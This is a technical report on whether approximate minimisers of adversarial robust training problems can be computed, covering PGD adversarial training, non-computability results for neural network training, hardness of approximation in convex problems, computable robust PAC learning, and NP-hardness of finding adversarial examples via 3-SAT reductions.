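# Can approximate minimisers of robust training problems be computed efficiently? The complexity of robust learning

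## What robust training asks for, and what counts as solving it

Robust training fits a machine-learning model so that small changes to an input do not make the model's answer wrong. It grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that a trained neural network misclassifies after changes too slight for a person to see. Ordinary training picks the model's parameters to make the average loss on a set of examples small, while robust training aims to keep that average small even if an opponent can replace each example with the nearby input that makes the loss largest.

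This optimisation problem can be written in one line, but it is much less clear whether a computer can solve it in a reasonable time, even approximately. The answer depends on the kind of model, what counts as an approximate solution, and whether the aim is to fit the training examples or to do well on new ones.

This report uses "robust" to describe models that are trained on clean data and tolerate later changes to their inputs. Learning theory also uses the word for algorithms that tolerate noisy or corrupted training data, which is a different problem.

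### The two objectives

Take n training examples, each an input xᵢ (a list of d numbers) with a label yᵢ. Let ℓ(θ, x, y) be the loss of the model with parameters θ on input x when the right label is y. The two training problems are:

- Ordinary: minimise over θ the average over i of ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).
- Robust: minimise over θ the average over i of [ the maximum over z in U(xᵢ) of ℓ(θ, z, yᵢ) ].

The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs an adversary may substitute for x, usually all points within distance r of x in a chosen norm. The quantity in square brackets is the robust loss. Its average over the sample is the robust empirical risk, and its average over the distribution that produced the data is the robust risk.

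Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard formulation for neural networks, though they trace such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald. They split it into two nested parts. The inner maximisation attacks the model by finding the worst perturbation of one input for fixed parameters. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to minimise the loss under such attacks.

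For example, suppose the model is a straight line in the plane, with loss 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Two positive examples are at (0, 2) and (4, 2), and two negative ones are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The horizontal line at height 1 classifies all four correctly. So does the tilted line through (0, 0.5) and (4, 1.5), so the ordinary objective is 0 for both.

Now let U(x) be the square that extends r = 0.8 from x in each direction. The horizontal line crosses none of the four squares, so its robust empirical risk is 0. The tilted line cuts a corner off the squares around (0, 0) and (4, 2), so its robust empirical risk is 1/2. The inner problem is to find the corners that a given line cuts off, and the outer problem is to find a line that cuts off none.

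If r increases to 1.2, the squares in each vertical pair overlap. A classifier gives each point in the overlap only one label, so every classifier, linear or not, fails on at least one square in each pair. The lowest possible robust empirical risk is therefore 1/2, which a classifier can achieve by labelling every point positive. The horizontal line, which made no errors at the smaller radius, now cuts all four squares and has robust empirical risk 1.

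The inner problem is easy for a straight line, because the worst point of a square is always one of its corners and the line's slope determines which one. A neural network's loss can have many separate peaks inside U(x), and no similarly simple rule identifies the highest.

### Adversarial training

The procedure that Mądry and colleagues proposed for neural networks is called adversarial training. For each training example, it starts from a random point of U(x) and takes several steps to increase the loss. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the result is outside U(x), replaces it with the nearest point inside. This method is known as projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure then treats the final point as if it were the worst perturbation, computes the gradient of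 the loss there with respect to θ, and takes an ordinary training step. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps and a radius of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps and a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

Neither half of this comes with a guarantee. PGD climbs to a local maximum, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the robust loss, and the gap can be large. When the same researchers trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against an attack that takes a single gradient step, the network reached 95.1% accuracy against that attack and 0.0% against PGD. PGD also leaves a gap, which more steps and starting points narrow. Their PGD-trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points.

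Their case for trusting PGD anyway is experimental. When they ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the maxima lay far apart. They concluded that the inner problem is tractable "at least from the perspective of first-order methods", meaning methods that use only gradients, but granted that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient search does not find. That reading seems right, because the experiment is good evidence about what gradient attacks find but does not determine the true maximum.

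The outer problem is also difficult, because a training step may not reduce the robust loss. The usual justification for the step is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. If the inner problem has a single worst perturbation, and the loss varies smoothly with θ, then the gradient of the robust loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. But networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, t), are not smooth everywhere, and PGD does not find the exact maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore calls adversarial training a heuristic to which the theorem does not strictly apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that an inner solution far from optimal can make the outer step misleading.

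Solving the inner maximisation exactly does not guarantee that a training step lowers the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues derived from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one worst perturbation does lower it, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The step can fail when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose there are two parameters, a and b, and two perturbations whose losses near a = b = 0 are 2a + b and −a + b, up to a shared constant, so that they tie at the origin. The gradient of the first is (2, 1), so a training step of size t moves the parameters to (−2t, −t). The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by t. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises however small t is, even though lowering b alone would reduce both losses.

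In practice the procedure does make progress. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But nobody knows the lowest attainable loss, so we can't tell how far above it the final loss lies. Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training still beats their corrected step on ReLU networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and that current theory does not explain why.

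### What counts as an approximate solution

Write R(θ) for the robust empirical risk. Parameters θ* are an approximate minimiser with accuracy ε if

R(θ*) ≤ inf R(θ) + ε,

where the infimum runs over all parameters in the model class. The infimum is the greatest lower bound on the achievable values, and the definition uses it because a smallest value may not exist. With the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label, a linear classifier that separates all the perturbation sets can always do a little better by scaling up its weights. Its loss tends to 0 without arriving. Approximate minimisers exist in that case for every ε > 0, and exact ones do not.

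An approximate minimiser is defined relative to the class and the radius. In the example with r = 1.2, "always answer positive" is an exact minimiser but a useless classifier. Being an approximate minimiser therefore guarantees accuracy only when a separate argument shows that the infimum is small.

Training can also minimise a different quantity from the one that matters. In classification, that is usually the error, 0 or 1, but gradient methods need a smooth loss, so practitioners substitute a surrogate such as cross-entropy. This is fairly harmless in ordinary training, because a suitable surrogate is an upper bound on the error, and pushing it down pushes the error down too. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, observed that this argument fails for the inner problem, where maximising an upper bound on the error need not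 produce an error. Suppose a three-class network gives the right class probability 0.34 and the others 0.33 each at one point of U(x), while at another it gives the right class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (1.08 against 0.80), so a perfect maximiser returns the first, which the network classifies correctly, and misses the adversarial example at the second.

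Robey and colleagues note that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large without any misclassification, as is true of upper bounds in general. With cross-entropy and K classes, however, a correctly classified point never has loss above ln K, and with two classes the failure cannot happen. Still, approximately minimising the surrogate robust risk is different from approximately minimising the robust error, and a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

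Local solutions are weaker still. In ordinary minimisation, a local solution is a point that no small adjustment improves. In a min-max problem the order of moves also matters, because the parameters are chosen first and the perturbations respond. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) treats adversarial training as a sequential game. The solution is a global minimax point, where θ has the smallest possible worst-case loss and the perturbations are the worst ones for that θ. At a saddle point, θ must also be the best choice when those perturbations are held fixed. According to *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025), saddle points may not exist when the loss is neither convex in θ nor concave in the perturbation, and global minimax points, saddle points and points where the gradients vanish need not coincide. An algorithm that finds a point where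 the gradients vanish may therefore not have found anything close to an approximate minimiser.

It is also hard to check, because evaluating the outer objective at even one θ typically takes a global maximisation (*A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems*, 2026). In ordinary training, by contrast, anyone can compute a given network's training loss by running it on the data.

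All of this concerns only the training sample, so a model can have robust empirical risk near the infimum and still have high robust risk on new inputs. Researchers see this in adversarially trained networks and call it robust overfitting.

### The vocabulary of hardness

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size of its input. Computer scientists use this as the working definition of "efficient". The definition is broad enough to include an algorithm that takes n^10 steps on an input of size n, but it excludes exhaustive search, whose number of steps typically grows exponentially.

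P is the class of yes/no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a long search to assemble but is easy to check once finished. "Does U(x) contain a point that this network misclassifies?" is in NP because a misclassified point proves a "yes". In coNP, every "no" has a short proof. "Does the network classify every point of U(x) correctly?" is in coNP because a misclassified point proves a "no".

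Robust training combines the two. Deciding whether some choice of parameters keeps the average loss below a given threshold for all allowed perturbations is a problem in Σ₂ᴾ, the class of questions of the form "there exists such that for all", provided that the parameters can be written with few enough digits. This class contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger. If so, its hardest problems could not be solved efficiently even with an instant solver for NP.

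One shows that a problem B is hard by reducing a hard problem A to it, which means efficiently translating every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, a conjecture that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

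If minimising the robust empirical risk exactly under 0–1 loss is NP-hard, then unless P equals NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the minimum in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. The risk on n examples is always a multiple of 1/n, so running such an algorithm with ε = 1/(2n) would return an exact minimiser in polynomial time. This argument does not cover a fixed ε, such as 0.1, so hardness in that case needs a separate proof.

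NP-hardness is also a worst-case property. If P differs from NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but one may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Average-case hardness is a stronger condition, under which instances drawn at random from a specified distribution are hard. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, since a code that can be broken for most keys is worthless. The difference matters for robust training because a hardness proof may use carefully constructed networks or data that no training run would produce.

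Learning theory also covers error on new data. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must output a classifier whose error on new examples is within ε of the lowest achievable in a given class. The realizable case assumes that some member of the class makes no errors, and the agnostic case drops this assumption. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper one may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members.

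The number of examples PAC learning needs depends on the VC dimension v of the class, which is the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, v is 3. Robust PAC learning keeps the same set-up but replaces error with robust risk. Montasser (2026) uses this framework in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, with a routine that minimises robust empirical risk, called an RERM oracle, as a building block. The paper treats adversarial training as a heuristic substitute for this oracle.

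### The open question

The question in its current form comes from Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*. They had proved that for certain classification tasks every network of a fixed size is inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist whose size varies with the data. They had also proved that ordinary training problems can have approximate minimisers that no algorithm can compute. In a closing discussion of robust optimisation, they wrote that "the big question" was whether the stable networks of variable size are approximate minimisers of robust problems, and then asked, "would such problems be computable and have efficient algorithms?"

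That sentence contains several questions, and it leads to others that anyone who wants a usable robust model has to face:

- Are the stable and accurate networks approximate minimisers of a robust objective at all, and if so for which loss, which radius and which class of networks, given that the class has to grow with the data?
- When an approximate minimiser exists, can any algorithm find it, however slowly, if it can read the data only to finite precision?
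- Can a polynomial-time algorithm find an exact minimiser, and for which models and perturbation sets?
- Does the problem become easier with an error of ε allowed, and how does the running time grow as ε shrinks?
- Is a local solution of the min-max problem easier to compute?
- How much does solving the training problem help on new data, and can a learner reach low robust risk without solving it?

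Bastounis and colleagues did not discuss local solutions or new data in that passage. The answers only partly constrain one another. If no algorithm can compute an approximate minimiser, no efficient algorithm can. But if exact minimisation is NP-hard, a coarse approximation may still be possible in polynomial time. An improper learner might also still match the best member of a class for which robust training is hard.

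## Whether an approximate minimiser that exists can be computed at all

A problem is computable if some algorithm always finishes with a correct answer, however long it takes. Bastounis and colleagues proved that, for some ordinary training problems, no algorithm is guaranteed to find an approximate minimiser, even though a long enough search through the possible parameters might seem bound to find one. Their proof reuses data they built for an earlier theorem about why accurate networks of a fixed size are unstable. The stable networks in their open question also come from that theorem.

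### Stable networks exist, but not at a fixed size

In the construction, inputs are points of the d-dimensional unit cube, with d at least 2, and the correct label depends only on the first coordinate. The label alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that get thinner as that coordinate approaches zero. Up to a constant factor, stripe k runs from 1/(k+1) to 1/k. The data distribution puts all its weight on one point per stripe, with less weight on the thinner stripes.

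The second coordinate also indicates each point's label. It is a small positive number δ for points labelled 1, and it is 0 for points labelled 0. A network with one unit per layer can output exactly the right label for every data point by multiplying this coordinate by 1/δ, without using the stripes. But shifting a point by δ removes this information.

Theorem 2.2 turns this into a general statement. Choose a perturbation size r, a probability p, a number q, and an architecture whose hidden layers have N₁, …, N_{L−1} ReLU units. Write M for the product (N₁+1)⋯(N_{L−1}+1). The construction sets δ in proportion to r. Draw n training examples and n validation examples (the theorem also allows unequal numbers), where 2n is at least C times the larger of p⁻³ and (qM)^{3/2}, for a fixed constant C. With probability above 1 − p, all of the following hold:

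- Some network with the chosen architecture labels all 2n points correctly, so it minimises any cost that is zero only for a perfect fit.
- For every network with that architecture, a single perturbation smaller than r makes the output wrong by at least 1/2 on q or more of the sampled points, although their correct labels stay the same.
- Another network, of a different size, gives the correct label everywhere within (Cn/p)⁻⁴ of every sampled point, measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

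The second claim follows from a counting argument. Along a straight line, the output of a network with this architecture consists of at most M straight pieces. Once the perturbation has erased the clue, the attacked points lie on a line and their labels alternate. A straight piece crosses any threshold at most once, so a piece that covers many alternating points gets about half of them wrong. With one hidden layer of 10 units, M is 11, and 33 alternating points are enough to force an error. A network that classifies the stripes correctly therefore has to grow with the number of stripes in the sample.

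The claim covers every network with the architecture, including any that adversarial training might find. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that, on these data, adversarial training at a fixed size can gain stability only by losing accuracy.

The theorem matters less in practice than this suggests, because the stable radius it guarantees is tiny. The proof requires C to be at least about 4 million and n to be at least C/2, which puts the radius below 10⁻⁵¹. Sharper constants would enlarge the radius but not remove the fourth power, which comes from the data. A sample of n points typically reaches stripe number n² or so, and that stripe is only about 1/n⁴ wide. However, the stable network ignores the second coordinate, so it withstands the attack that defeats the fixed-size networks, even when δ is large.

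The theorem also gives no lower bound on the robust risk. It shows that a fixed-size network fails near some sampled points, which may be rare. The construction in the proof shows that a single hidden layer of 1,000 units can handle the first 500 stripes. The data distribution puts only about 5% of its weight on later stripes, so this network has robust risk of at most about 5% at radius 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Doubling the width lowers this bound to about 3.4%, but at a smaller radius.

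### Minimisers that no algorithm computes

Theorem 3.4 depends on how precisely an algorithm can access its input. Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly, and ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds even 1/3. Bastounis and colleagues therefore let an algorithm obtain the training inputs to within 2⁻ᵏ, for any k and as often as needed, but never their exact values. The algorithm must succeed for every valid choice of approximations. This model is standard in the theory of computing with real numbers, and the mathematician Steve Smale called for work on models of this kind in his list of problems for the 21st century.

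The theorem again fixes an architecture and considers training sets of n ≥ 3M points. It assumes that the accuracy ε is small enough that any network with cost at most ε comes within some ε̂ < 1/2 of every label. Then for every randomised algorithm and every p below 1/2, there are training sets on which the algorithm fails with probability above p, even though approximate minimisers exist and points with different labels are a known distance apart. This holds even if the algorithm only has to output the values that some approximate minimiser takes on the training points, rather than the network's weights. When it fails, its output is at least 1/4 − 3ε̂/4 away from the values of any approximate minimiser.

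For an algorithm without randomness, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take the first n striped points with δ = 0, so that all of them lie on a line. By the counting argument, every network with the architecture is off by at least 1/2 at some point.
2. Run the algorithm on these data. It must stop after finitely many readings, the finest of them to within 2⁻ᵏ, say.
3. Now make δ positive but smaller than 2⁻ᵏ. The old readings are still valid, so the algorithm gives the same answer.
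4. With δ > 0 the clue is back, and some network fits every label exactly. Every approximate minimiser is now within ε̂ of every label.
5. The right answers in the two cases differ by at least 1/2 − ε̂ at some training point. One answer cannot be close to both, so in one case the error is at least half that difference.

Randomness helps only a little. An algorithm could toss a coin to decide whether to assume δ = 0 and be right half the time, which is why the bound stops at 1/2.

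The formal proof uses the Solvability Complexity Index, which ranks problems by the number of successive limits an algorithm needs to reach the solution. Any rule whose output depends on finitely many readings counts as an algorithm, a much broader class than real computers can run. The definition allows a machine that can obtain an approximate minimiser for every inexact data set it reads, so the result does not depend on bad local minima. On this family of data, one limit is enough, because an algorithm can answer as if δ = 0 until a reading shows otherwise. Its answers are eventually right for every δ, but if δ is 0, no finite number of readings can confirm it.

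### How much Theorem 3.4 rules out

The theorem requires more accuracy than it appears to. A mean squared error of ε guarantees only that each output is within √(nε) of its label. For that bound to be less than 1/2, ε must be below 1/(4n), or 0.00025 for a thousand examples. A network that outputs 1/2 everywhere has a mean squared error of 1/4, so it is an approximate minimiser with ε = 1/4 whether or not δ is zero. The theorem leaves open the cases where ε is between 1/(4n) and 1/4.

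The theorem also needs a data set that is large compared with M, and M grows quickly with depth. Two hidden layers of 100 units give M = 10,201, so the theorem needs about 30,600 examples. With ten such layers, it needs more than 10²⁰. The argument therefore concerns networks too small to fit the data along a line, whereas modern networks often have more parameters than training examples.

The failures can also be very sparse. Within each family of data sets that differ only in δ, an algorithm that outputs the labels is correct for every positive δ and wrong only at δ = 0.

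The most important practical objection is that stored data are finite-precision numbers. A pixel value of 127 is exactly 127, and a program can check whether a coordinate equals zero, so the theorem does not apply to training on the file as stored. It applies when the file contains measurements of a continuous quantity and the correct answer depends on the true values rather than the stored ones.

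### The robust objective

Theorem 3.4 concerns the ordinary objective, so it does not settle whether approximate minimisers of robust empirical risk are computable. Its proof does not extend directly to the robust case, but elementary arguments settle parts of the question.

Suppose first that the network can be any size and that perturbation sets with different labels do not touch. An algorithm can read the data until it has verified the gaps between these sets, then write down a network with a flat-topped bump over each set labelled 1. For the usual cube-shaped sets, this network needs a few times nd units, and its robust loss is 0 on every example. The stable networks of Theorem 2.2 also have robust loss 0 within their guaranteed radius, so they are exact minimisers of the robust empirical risk over any class that contains them. This answers the existence part of the open question for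 these data, but the answer is not very useful because a network that memorises its training set may do badly on new inputs.

The problem is harder when the architecture is fixed. For squared loss, let V(r) be the lowest achievable robust empirical risk at radius r. An algorithm that knows the inputs to within η can bound V(r) by solving two training problems with perturbation sets centred on the measured inputs. Sets of radius r + η contain the true sets and give an upper bound, while sets of radius r − η lie inside the true sets and give a lower bound. Both problems have exactly known data, so Tarski's decision procedure can in principle solve them, because it settles any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. The algorithm refines its measurements until the two bounds agree to within the desired accuracy. A near-minimiser for the larger sets is then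 also an approximate minimiser for the true ones.

This works at every radius where V is continuous. V never falls as r grows, so it can jump at only countably many radii. Ordinary training is the case r = 0, where no smaller radius is available to supply the lower bound. Theorem 3.4 uses this gap.

The difficulty can return at a radius where the optimum jumps. In the earlier example of a line separating four points, the squares around the positive points (at height 2) and the negative points (at height 0) just touch when r = 1. If the positive points are actually higher by a tiny amount t, a line between heights 1 and 1 + t has robust empirical risk 0. If the negative points are higher by 2t, the same line cuts all four squares, while the best classifier has risk 1/2. Finite readings of the data cannot distinguish the two cases, so no deterministic algorithm achieves an accuracy finer than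 1/4 in both.

None of this says that robust training is practical. Tarski's procedure is hopelessly slow even for small networks.

### Thresholds in convex problems

Similar barriers appear in convex optimisation, which most people regard as the easy kind. Suppose a buyer needs one tonne of grain. One seller charges 1 per tonne and another charges 1 + t, where t may be negative. Choosing the amounts x₁ and x₂ is a linear program:

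minimise x₁ + (1 + t)x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The solution is (1, 0) if t is positive and (0, 1) if t is negative. If t = 0, every split is a solution. Suppose an algorithm can read t only approximately, and every reading is 0. When the algorithm stops, t could still be slightly positive or slightly negative, so its answer must be close to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). These points are √2 apart, so any answer is at least √2/2 (about 0.71) from one of them. The even split (1/2, 1/2) is within √2/2 of a solution for every t. An algorithm can therefore guarantee an answer within ε of a true minimiser if and only if ε is at least √2/2. If the order were a hundredth of a tonne instead, the threshold would be about 0.0071.

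Researchers call this generalised hardness of approximation. In *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) contrast it with the classical version, in which an approximation becomes infeasible below some threshold only if P differs from NP. The generalised version does not depend on that conjecture. They state their result for basis pursuit, which seeks the solution of a linear system whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. For every whole number K, some class of these problems has its threshold at exactly 10⁻ᴷ.

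They also study diagonal linear networks, a simple model that theorists use to understand gradient descent, and show that training from very small initial weights leads to a network close to a basis pursuit solution. How small these weights must be depends on the data, and no single bound works for all data, because such a bound would yield an algorithm that the threshold rules out.

*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves that linear programming, basis pursuit and Lasso, a related method for fitting sparse models, all have classes of inputs for which no algorithm can produce K correct digits of a minimiser for every input. For these classes, some algorithm produces K − 1 digits, but no bound on its running time exists, while K − 2 digits take only polynomial time. Even with access to a perfect solver, no algorithm can always tell whether a given program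 has produced K correct digits.

The same paper explains why convex optimisation still works so well. For basis pursuit with noisy measurements, under a standard condition on the measurements, the threshold is about as large as the noise, so the digits that cannot be computed would carry little information.

These thresholds measure the distance to a true minimiser, whereas an approximate minimiser only needs an objective value close to the lowest. In the grain example, the even split's objective value exceeds the minimum by at most |t|/2, and an algorithm can read t until it has established that this excess is negligible. Theorem 3.4 is stronger because the lowest achievable objective value itself jumps as δ reaches 0, so an algorithm cannot achieve a near-optimal value either.

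Lee, Boche and Kutyniok turned the pattern in the grain example into a general criterion in *Computability of Optimizers* (2023). Roughly, if two regions of possible inputs touch, but the minimisers for one stay at least κ away from those for the other, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can find minimisers with a guaranteed error below κ/2. They applied this to a ReLU network with three inputs, three hidden units, no biases and fixed output weights. For 14 or more training examples, no algorithm can return loss-minimising weights with a guaranteed error below 4. As they acknowledge, this result concerns weights, and networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They also give problems in which the optimal value is computable but the minimiser is not. For such problems, an iterative method may converge to a minimiser, but no computable stopping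 rule can guarantee that it has come close.

One response is to check the answer after training, as Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) do in *Trustworthy AI in numerics* for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. They argue that bounds proved in advance cannot generally guarantee a trained network's accuracy, so they compute a rigorous error bound for the particular network that training produced. They certified an error of at most 0.0052 for one network trained on the heat equation. They cite the 2021 paper on adversarial attacks, which they list as forthcoming in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics*, for the claim that non-convex network training also has non-computable cases.

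Checking a solution can work for robust training as well. Losses are never negative, so a network whose robust empirical risk is provably below ε is an approximate minimiser, whatever procedure found it. The check is inconclusive when the risk is high, because the lowest achievable risk may be high too.

### What a promise or rounding restores

The obstacle in Theorem 3.4 disappears if a perfect fit is guaranteed to exist. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) proved in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that when the training labels come from an unknown network of a given architecture, an algorithm can find a network of that architecture that fits every label to within ε, for any ε and any sample size. For example, it can try parameter settings one by one, and check each to higher and higher precision, until one provably fits. This search ends because a perfect fit exists.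 For the striped data, the guarantee rules out δ = 0, the only case without a perfect fit. A similar search works for the robust empirical risk when its infimum is known to be 0.

Boche and colleagues show that for any learning algorithm and any sample size, there is a network that the algorithm cannot reconstruct exactly from any sample of that size. The network can be chosen so that the parameters the algorithm returns are further than any given distance from every parameter setting that would give the right function.

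They then consider quantisation, which replaces real numbers with values from a fixed grid, as digital hardware does. In quantised versions of classification and training, the non-computability either does not arise or can be overcome to some degree. But they add that no algorithm can round all real inputs correctly. Rounding jumps at the boundary between two grid values, and finite-precision approximations of a number may never show which side of the boundary it is on. Quantisation can therefore make the stored problem solvable, but it does not guarantee that the stored problem faithfully represents the original.

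### Robust learning can be uncomputable without real numbers

Problems can also arise when an algorithm can read its inputs exactly. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies this case, using whole numbers as inputs. A class is computably learnable if it has a PAC learner that is an algorithm and the classifiers this learner outputs are also algorithms that always finish. Running time does not matter. The definition of computable robust learning is the same, with robust risk in place of ordinary error.

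Some classes are computably learnable, and also robustly learnable by a learner that need not be computable, but are provably not computably robustly learnable. This holds even when an algorithm can decide whether z belongs to U(x), the set of allowed perturbations of x, for any x and z. The result also covers improper learners, since its definition of computable robust learning lets the learner output any computable classifier, including one outside the class.

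A small example shows how such a gap can arise, although it defeats only proper learners. List all computer programs as 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inputs are the program numbers i, the pairs (i, t) for t = 1, 2, 3, …, and one extra point c. An adversary may replace i by any pair (i, t), and may not change anything else. The class has two members:

- Classifier h labels (i, t) as 1 if program i stops at exactly step t, and labels everything else 0.
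- Classifier g labels c as 1 and everything else 0.

Both are easy to compute, since h only has to run program i for t steps. With just two classifiers, ordinary learning only requires counting their errors on the sample and choosing the better one. Robust learning is also possible in principle, because a learner that knew each classifier's robust loss on a large enough sample could identify the better one.

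Now suppose the input is i with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, and the correct label is always 0. The robust risk of g is 1/3. The robust risk of h is 2/3 if program i stops and 0 if it runs for ever. A proper learner accurate to within 0.1 must usually choose g if the program stops and h if it does not. Running such a learner on every possible sample of the required size would therefore determine whether program i stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. An improper learner can avoid this problem by labelling every input 0, which is why the theorem of Gourdeau and colleagues needs a more elaborate construction.

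In this example, the robust loss of h depends on infinitely many perturbations, and no algorithm can evaluate it. Gourdeau and colleagues show that a computable robust loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for computable robust learning. They also find computably learnable classes whose robust loss is computable, but for which no algorithm minimises the robust empirical risk on every sample. These classes therefore have no computable RERM oracle, and the standard way of extending a robust learner from the realizable case to the agnostic case relies on one.

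The computable robust shattering dimension was proposed as a counterpart to the VC dimension for computable robust learning. It must be finite for such learning to be possible, but a finite value does not guarantee it.

The example fails if every U(x) is a finite set that an algorithm can list, because the algorithm can then evaluate the robust loss by trying each member. This is the case for digital images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, and at the usual radius of 8 each can take up to 17 values. If the network's parameters also have a fixed number of bits, an algorithm can in principle find an exact minimiser by trying every setting against every perturbation, but a single image can have as many as 17³⁰⁷² perturbations, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

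## How hard it is to find the worst perturbation and the most robust weights

An algorithm that finds the worst perturbation of an image without trying them all has to use the way the network computes its answer. Probably no such algorithm works for every ReLU network, because a fairly small one can evaluate a logical formula, and attacking it can then amount to searching for values of the variables that make the formula true.

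### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proofs start from 3-SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, by OR. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Checking one assignment is easy, but the number of assignments doubles with each new variable. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is both in NP and NP-hard.

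Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced 3-SAT to the question of whether a ReLU network has an input and an output that both lie within given limits. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, adapted the idea to adversarial examples. Take the formula

(a OR b OR c) AND (a OR b OR NOT c).

Let the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for a, b and c. Each input can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as "true". The adversary starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and may change each input by up to r = 0.5, which makes every combination of truth values available. The network has four stages:

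1. **Rounding.** Compute t₁ = 10 × [max(0, x₁ − 0.5) − max(0, x₁ − 0.6)], which is 0 if x₁ is at most 0.5 and 1 if it is at least 0.6. Do the same for t₂ and t₃.
2. **NOT.** The negation of t₃ is 1 − t₃.
3. **OR.** The first clause is y₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − t₁ − t₂ − t₃), which is 0 only if all three values are 0. Replacing t₃ by 1 − t₃ gives the second clause, y₂ = 1 − max(0, t₃ − t₁ − t₂).
4. **AND.** The output is z = max(0, y₁ + y₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both clauses are true.

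The classifier outputs 1 if z is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At the centre every t is 0, so y₁ = 0 and the output is 0. Raising x₁ to 0.6 sets a to true, which satisfies both clauses and changes the output to 1. That point is an adversarial example, and rounding any other adversarial example also gives a satisfying assignment. If the formula had no satisfying assignment, the classifier would output 0 at all 1,331 points of the cube.

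This network uses nine ReLU units, and the number grows only in proportion to the number of variables and clauses. A polynomial-time attack that always succeeded when success was possible would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. One detail is missing from the example. If setting every variable to false satisfies the formula, the network needs a few extra units that force the answer 0 at the exact centre. (The OR gate printed in Marro and Lombardi's appendix outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 0, which must be a slip. The gate above comes from Katz and colleagues and does not have this problem.)

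Deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within distance r of an input is NP-complete when distance is the largest change to any coordinate (Marro and Lombardi, Theorem 3.1). Corollaries extend the result to other norms and to attacks that must produce one particular wrong class. Deciding whether the classifier gives the same answer on all of U(x) is therefore coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that an attack exists, but no comparable scheme of short proofs covers every robust input unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

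### Repairs to the proof

The rounding stage is essential. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the adversary could set all three to 0.55, which makes every t equal to 1/2. The negation of 1/2 is also 1/2, so the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5. The OR gate then outputs 1, and every 3-SAT formula would appear satisfiable. Marro and Lombardi avoid this by assuming that inputs come from a finite grid, as image files do.

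Katz and colleagues allowed each input to be any real number from 0 to 1 and tried to keep it close to 0 or 1. For each input x they added units that compute max(0, s − x) + max(0, x − 1 + s), where s is a small constant, and required the result to lie between 0 and s. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including x = 0.5, where the result is 0. Requiring the result to equal s would work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

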